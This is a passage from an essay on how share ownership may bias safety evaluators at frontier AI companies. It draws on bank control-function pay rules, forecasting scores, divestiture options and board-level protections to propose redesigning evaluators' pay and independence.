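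Carlsmith sees the donations as a reason to accept shares. He guesses that people with values like his should be glad, on balance, that some Anthropic employees accepted shares, though that depends on how much they give and to whom. This is a weak argument against Scholl's proposal, because most of the pledged money belongs to the founders. If Anthropic paid 100 evaluators in cash, charities would lose only a small part of what they expect.

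### Whether equity has biased any AI risk assessment

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing risk assessments by AI company staff with and without shares, and there is no public case in which someone showed that an evaluator softened a finding to protect her equity. This is not reassuring, because outsiders rarely see drafts of a safety report and do not know how many shares its writers own, and the writers themselves would not know about the bias if it were unconscious.

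The most suggestive event was the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, though it concerned loyalty to an executive rather than a test result. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Employees had been about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. But many of them admired Altman, the board had hardly explained its decision, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so nobody can tell from the letter how much the shares mattered.

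An AI company could test whether owning its shares biases safety evaluators. It could give the same anonymised results to evaluators with large and small holdings, and to outside experts with none, and ask each person how likely the model was to cause serious harm. If evaluators with larger holdings consistently gave lower estimates, the company would have reason to worry that the shares were influencing their judgment.

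Early employees usually own the most shares, but they also have the most experience, so comparing them with later employees could confuse the effects of shares and experience. A fairer comparison would be between people who joined just before and just after a jump in the company's value. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that a funding round in February 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion. A researcher hired shortly before that round probably received more shares for the same nominal pay than one hired shortly after, even though the two would have nearly the same experience.

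A study with 30 evaluators in each group and one estimate from each evaluator could reliably detect only a large difference, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Asking each evaluator about several models, or pooling results from several companies, would let it detect smaller differences. The companies already know how many shares each evaluator owns, so the test would take little more than a few days of their evaluators' time.

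## How pay for internal safety staff could be redesigned

Banks also employ people to check their own colleagues. Risk managers limit how much the traders can lose, compliance staff look for violations of the law, and internal auditors test whether both groups are doing their jobs. Regulators call these units control functions. Their staff work for the company they check, as safety staff at a frontier developer do, so the rules on their pay are a closer model for AI companies than the rules for analysts or outside auditors.

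### What bank regulators require

If the head of a trading desk helps decide a risk manager's bonus, the risk manager has a reason to let the desk take bigger risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators from the main financial centres tried to stop this. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), which the Financial Stability Board later took over, call for control staff to be independent, have authority, and earn pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. The commentary also warns that paying them too little could leave a bank with weaker risk managers who have little authority.

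The principles are not law, but the European Union wrote this one into its Capital Requirements Directive. Under Article 92, a bank must pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own jobs, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". The board's pay committee must directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers. Under EU guidelines, most of a control employee's pay should also be fixed.

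These rules still allow a risk manager to own the bank's shares. Another article of the directive requires large banks to pay at least half of senior employees' bonuses, including those of the heads of control functions, in shares or similar instruments. Regulators wanted the people who could bring down a bank to lose money if it failed.

Owning company shares creates a smaller conflict of interest for a risk manager at a large bank than for a safety evaluator at an AI company. A risk manager might hold $1 million in shares of a bank with 20 businesses of equal value. If her warning halves the value of one business, the bank loses 2.5 percent of its value and she loses $25,000. An AI company may depend on a single family of models, and an evaluator with the same holding would lose close to $500,000 if her warning halved the value of that business.

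An AI company could therefore obey the wording of Article 92 and change very little. The "business area" that its evaluators check is almost the whole company, so a useful rule would also have to stop their pay from depending on the company's total profits and share price.

### Whether strong risk managers made banks safer

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied American lenders that made subprime mortgages and sold them on to investors. A lender that expects to sell a loan has little reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Stronger risk management departments partly corrected this. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, explain that Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by her share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and that lenders with more powerful risk managers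 had fewer defaults. (Elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as a measure of the finance chief's power, so it is unclear whose pay mattered.)

Ellul and Yerramilli scored the risk functions of 72 large American banks, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, made her an executive, paid her enough to be among its top five earners, and brought her pay closer to the chief executive's total pay. The other two measures were the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. In a typical year, only about one in five banks had a chief risk officer among its five best-paid executives.

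The banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and their shares fell less on their worst days. But a cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and respect its risk managers, without either causing the other. This may be part of the explanation, since the banks that had the worst days during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time and found that it tended to be less risky in the year after its score rose. They think changes in a bank's appetite for risk can explain only part of the pattern, but admit that it is very hard to separate the effect of that appetite from the effect of the risk function.

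Laws that force banks to strengthen their risk functions have a worse record. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks with more than $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took. The finding on chief risk officers is less certain. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) acknowledged on a Columbia Law School blog that too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for one of their two methods to work.

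A bank can obey such a law by appointing a risk officer and still ignore her advice. Whom she reports to probably matters more than her title. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

These studies offer almost no evidence about shares. Ellul and Yerramilli left share awards out of their pay measure, so two risk officers with the same salary could score the same even if one held no shares and the other held a great many. The bank evidence supports paying safety staff well and letting them report to the board more strongly than it supports taking their shares away. The case for taking shares away rests mainly on the experiments and the studies of analysts.

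### Which employees a rule should cover

A pay rule could define the staff it covers by their duties, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does. The law gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whatever their title. This is a better starting point than a rule for everyone with "safety" in their job title. That rule would cover researchers who never advise on a release, and a company could escape it by changing the titles.

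That definition is still broad for a pay rule, since it could include an engineer who maintains a filter against dangerous requests. The main concern is people whose judgement affects a release and whose colleagues can't easily check it. Applied to five employees of an imaginary developer, the rule might work like this:

| Employee | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist who judges whether a model could help someone make a weapon | Yes | Few colleagues could spot a biased judgement |
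| Engineer who runs automated tests | No | A colleague can repeat them |
| Manager who edits the risk report | Yes | She can soften its conclusions |
| Researcher who studies how models store facts | Not until someone consults her about a release | Her usual work does not affect the decision |
| Vice-president who sets the biologist's bonus | Yes, unless she gives up that power | She can reward a convenient answer |

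The SEC's ownership ban covers everyone who supervises an audit, up to the head of the accounting firm. At Anthropic, the same approach would cover founders worth an estimated $20 billion each. A company is unlikely to make its founders sell all their shares to keep its evaluators impartial. It would be easier to bar those executives from setting the evaluators' pay or editing their reports.

Staff also move between teams. An evaluator who plans to return to product engineering in six months and receive a large grant of shares there has a reason to keep managers happy now. A company could set an internal cooling-off period, granting her no shares until a year after she leaves the evaluation team.

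### Who sets their pay and who can dismiss them

The British bank HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008. In 2009 Paul Moore, its former head of regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast, and that its chief executive had then dismissed him and given his job to a sales manager. The bank replied that an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG had found no merit in his claims. Whoever was right, the chief executive should not have been able to make that decision alone.

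EU law bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without the approval of the board's non-executive members. EU data protection law similarly protects data protection officers, who check whether their employer handles personal data lawfully. The employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing that job, but it can dismiss them for other reasons, such as theft.

An AI company could give a committee of outside directors the power to hire and dismiss its head of safety evaluation and to set her pay. She would then set her staff's pay within a budget that the committee also controlled. If executives controlled the budget, they could shut down a troublesome evaluator's team even though they couldn't fire her. The committee's members should not own many shares themselves, which would be unusual because listed companies commonly pay directors partly in shares.

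California's whistleblower rules help evaluators below the top job. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. It may not protect an evaluator who only writes that a test result looks ambiguous, and she would find it hard to prove that she missed a promotion because of one pessimistic report.

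Guaranteed severance pay would cover more of these cases. The evaluator in the earlier example expected to lose $50,000 in salary if she gave a warning, because she might be dismissed and spend a year without work. If the company had to pay a year's salary to any evaluator it dismissed without proving misconduct to the board committee, that expected loss would disappear. The company would pay nothing until it dismissed someone.

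### Which results may affect a bonus

It is easy to rule out basing an evaluator's bonus on revenue, release dates or the share price, but harder to decide what the bonus should reward. Paying her for each danger she finds would encourage false alarms, and penalising those would encourage her to keep quiet.

Weather forecasters have a formula that avoids both problems, the Brier score. The evaluator states a probability, q, that something will happen, such as outside testers breaking a model's safeguards within a month. The result counts as 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail, and her penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the result. If she really believes the probability is p, the penalty she should expect is:

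p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right-hand side does not depend on what she reports. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. With $100,000 at stake, an evaluator who believed the safeguards had a 60 percent chance of failing but reported 30 percent would lose an extra $9,000 on average.

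However, the formula gives little incentive to report the risk of rare disasters honestly. An evaluator who believed the risk was 3 percent and reported 1 percent would lose only $40 on average. If she also owned $10 million in shares, and an honest report would lower the price by 5 percent, honesty would cost her $500,000. A larger bonus would not fix this, because more than a billion dollars would have to be at stake to match that loss. The score also rewards her only for reporting what she believes, so the bonus would do little about unconscious bias, except by showing her over time that her forecasts were too optimistic.

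The Brier score therefore suits predictions that someone can check within weeks. A fixed salary is safer for judgements about catastrophes, with outside experts reviewing the reasoning in a sample of reports. They should see the reports before anyone knows how the model turned out, since whether a judgement proves right depends on luck as well as care.

### What could replace the shares

The choice of replacement determines how much money a person loses by making a safety finding. The table compares awards worth $1 million today. The options let their holder buy shares at half the current price, and the diversified fund has 2 percent of its money in the company.

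| Form of pay | Company's value falls 5% | Company's value falls 50% | Company's value doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | −$50,000 | −$500,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Options | −$100,000 | −$1,000,000 | +$2,000,000 |
| Cash paid now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed sum paid in three years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diversified fund | −$1,000 | −$10,000 | +$20,000 |

The options lose twice as much as the shares because $1 million buys options on twice as many shares. Anthropic's older options behave almost exactly like shares because their average exercise price is only $2.91, but new options exercisable at today's share price would be the worst of the three for an evaluator. In the threshold model, with a weight of 1,000 on her own money, the 5 percent fall would raise her threshold for giving a warning from 1 percent to 2 percent with the options, 1.5 percent with the shares, and 1.01 percent with the fund.

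The figures for the fund are correct only if none of its other investments lose value. A frightening discovery about one company's model could also lower the share prices of its competitors and chip suppliers. If 30 percent of the fund were in AI-related shares and they all fell 5 percent, the evaluator would lose $15,000. A fund that excluded these companies would avoid most of this loss, and many asset managers could easily build one.

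A fixed sum paid later gives an evaluator a reason to stay, as unvested shares do. But if she would forfeit $1 million on dismissal, a manager has more power over her than if the company had already paid her. The company could reduce that power by letting her keep the award unless the board committee found serious misconduct. She could also lose the money if the company went bankrupt, so a warning that raised the risk of bankruptcy by one percentage point would cost her $10,000 on average. The company could reduce that expected loss by paying her in quarterly instalments instead of all at the end.

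A good package for most evaluators would be a high salary plus a deferred award that the company invests in a fund without AI shares. The award can grow, so it keeps some of the attraction of shares.

The company should also bar evaluators from investing in it or betting against it. Otherwise they could use their cash to buy its shares, or profit from an unfavorable report by betting that the share price would fall.

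### Shares that staff already own

Changing new share awards is easier than dealing with the shares safety staff already have. A researcher who joined Anthropic early might have $6 million in vested shares and $4 million in unvested ones, and both would bias her even if the company never gave her another share.

The company can exchange unvested shares for fixed sums paid on the same vesting dates. To keep anyone from timing the exchange to their advantage, it could announce the exchange date in advance, include the whole evaluation team, and base the sums on the average share price over the previous month.

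She would have to sell the vested shares herself, but insider trading law can stop someone who knows about unreleased models from selling. US securities rules let an employee who has no inside information adopt a written plan that fixes her future sales, which can then go ahead even if she learns something important later. Employees who are not directors or officers must wait 30 days after adopting a plan before the first sale. A new evaluator could adopt one before her first day on the team. If she sold in 12 equal monthly lots and the price held steady, she would still have $3 million of the original $6 million after six months. Someone without shares should therefore sign the most important findings until she has sold all of hers.

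A blind trust would not help much by itself. The owner hands her investments to an independent trustee, who doesn't tell her what he buys or sells, but she still knows what she put in. Under US government rules, officials count as having an interest in the original holdings until the trustee tells them that he has sold those holdings or that they are almost worthless. A trust full of Anthropic shares would therefore leave an evaluator as conflicted as before, unless the trustee had instructions to sell them quickly.

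Recusal suits an official or an outside evaluator, who can work on another company's model. An Anthropic employee who stayed out of every decision about Anthropic's models would have nothing left to evaluate. Recusal could still be useful for an employee who is selling her shares over a few months, or for a specialist the team rarely consults.

Capital gains tax makes selling shares less attractive. Federal officials who must sell to avoid a conflict of interest can defer the tax until they sell the replacement investment. To qualify, they must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale and reinvest the proceeds within 60 days, for example in a diversified fund. Henry Paulson used this rule when he left Goldman Sachs to become Treasury Secretary in 2006 and sold almost $500 million of the bank's shares.

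For someone with $10 million in shares that had cost her almost nothing, the deferral would be valuable but not enormous. Without it, she would pay $2.4 million in federal tax and invest $7.6 million. If the fund grew by 5 percent a year and she cashed out after ten years, she would have about $11.3 million after tax. With the deferral, she could invest the full $10 million and end up with about $12.4 million, a difference of $1.1 million.

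Congress would have to extend the deferral to AI evaluators, and voters might dislike a tax break for such wealthy people. A company could also reimburse the evaluators for the tax. The deferral covers only capital gains, so employees would still owe the income tax that is usually due when stock units vest or when they exercise ordinary options.

### What companies and codes already do

No frontier developer appears to have announced a separate pay plan for its safety staff. Anthropic has gone further with the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect most of the board, which is the trust's one major formal power, according to The Information.

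The trust could do more to help evaluators. One AI safety researcher suggested that someone on Anthropic's alignment science team should report regularly to the trustees. Ideally, this person would own no shares and work for the trust, so that Anthropic could not fire her. The researcher also wanted the trust to hire more full-time staff. An Anthropic employee defended the present arrangement, saying that the trustees are a backstop and do not manage the company day to day. But the trustees need reliable information even in that role, and a single independent employee would cost very little.

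Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. This is useful for reporting a broken rule, but less so for an evaluator who thinks her manager has understated a risk, because reasonable people can disagree about the right wording.

An internal audit unit could look for such changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unit that reports directly to the board. It could audit the models, the security and monitoring systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Today's outside checks mostly cover the models, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether a company as a whole follows its own safety policies.

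Auditing decisions is also the cheapest of the three, because it needs fewer AI specialists and a company's governance changes more slowly than its models. The auditors could compare the evaluators' first draft with the version that reached the board, ask who made each change, and check that nobody outside the pay committee had influenced an evaluator's bonus. They would have to work quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, so about three would be finished between annual audits.

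Internal auditors are employees too, and an AI company would probably offer them shares. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed team in which an employee leads the unit and outside specialists do some of the work. This could let the company control sensitive information more tightly than hiring an outside firm for everything. The unit's head should have the same pay and protection as internal evaluators, while the specialists could follow the stricter rules for outside evaluators.

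The closest thing to an official rule on safety staff pay is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published to help developers follow the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, companies should promote a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code's examples of how to do this include giving staff incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.

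A regulator could argue that paying evaluators in shares conflicts with this example, but a company could answer that it meets the measure in other ways, such as anonymous reporting channels. The code is voluntary, and companies may use other means to show that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start in August 2026. The Commission could make Measure 8.3 much more useful by adding one sentence saying that the pay of people who assess serious risks should not depend on the company's revenue or share price.

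### Whether good evaluators would stay

Star analysts left the investment banks after the 2003 reforms cut their bonuses, and evaluators might leave an AI company that took away their shares. The Financial Stability Forum similarly expected that banks that changed their pay rules alone would return to normal industry practice in the long run because they had to compete for staff.

AI companies could try to avoid this by agreeing on a common pay rule for evaluators, but in the United States, competitors that agree on how to pay their staff risk breaking antitrust law. A rule from a legislature or regulator would avoid that risk and also cover companies that would not have joined the agreement.

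The problem is easier to solve at a company whose shares trade on an exchange. An employee of a private company who receives cash instead of shares misses out, because most people cannot buy those shares at any price. Anyone can buy a listed company's shares, and the market price already reflects what investors expect the company to earn. An evaluator with no special insight should therefore value $1 million in cash at least as highly as $1 million in shares that she can't sell for years, because the cash carries less risk. Many employees will disagree, since people who join an AI company tend to believe in it. Those who disagree most strongly may also be those whose optimism would affect their test results.

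The company could offer a premium to change their minds. At Anthropic's average staff cost, paying 100 evaluators 20 percent more would cost an extra $26 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of what the company spends on staff. Engineers might resent the premium, but they would still have the chance of a fortune, which the evaluators had given up.

Nobody has published figures on how many safety staff would leave or refuse a job under such a plan. A company could find out by offering new evaluators a choice between $1 million in shares and a cash sum, set at $1 million, $1.2 million or $1.5 million for different groups. If most people took the cash at $1.2 million, the company would know roughly what a compulsory rule would cost. It should offer the choice only temporarily, because the people with the strongest faith in the company would keep choosing shares.

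### Managers who keep their shares

A company could design its evaluators' pay well and still ignore what they find. Ellul and Yerramilli write that banks may appoint risk managers only to satisfy their supervisors, while traders keep the real power. Managers at an AI company are under heavy pressure to ignore damaging findings. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion before the new money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A finding that cut the resulting $965 billion valuation by 5 percent would have cost shareholders about $48 billion.

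The earlier example of 100 dangerous models shows how pay and power interact. The evaluator without shares warned about 90 of them, and the one with shares warned about 45. Here is how many of these models the company would stop if its managers acted on different proportions of the warnings:

| Share of warnings that managers act on | Evaluator without shares | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
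| 20% | 18 | 9 |
| 50% | 45 | 22 or 23 |
| 80% | 72 | 36 |

Changing the evaluators' pay would stop nine more dangerous models at a company that ignores most warnings, and 36 more at a company that acts on most of them. An evaluator who owns shares but whom managers usually heed would also stop more dangerous models (36) than an impartial one whom they usually ignore (18). If managers trust a shareholder's warnings more because she gives fewer false alarms, the impartial evaluator's advantage within the same company would shrink, and at some companies the shareholder could stop more dangerous models.

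Companies could let the head of evaluation delay a release, which is more realistic than a veto. A veto would stop managers from ignoring evaluators, but no company is likely to let an evaluator block a product indefinitely, and an evaluator with that much power might stop too many safe models. If the head of evaluation objected in writing, the company would have to wait two weeks before releasing the model. The chief executive would have to send the board and, at Anthropic, the trustees a signed explanation for disagreeing, with the evaluators' original report attached. He could still release the model afterwards, but the directors would have had time to stop him.
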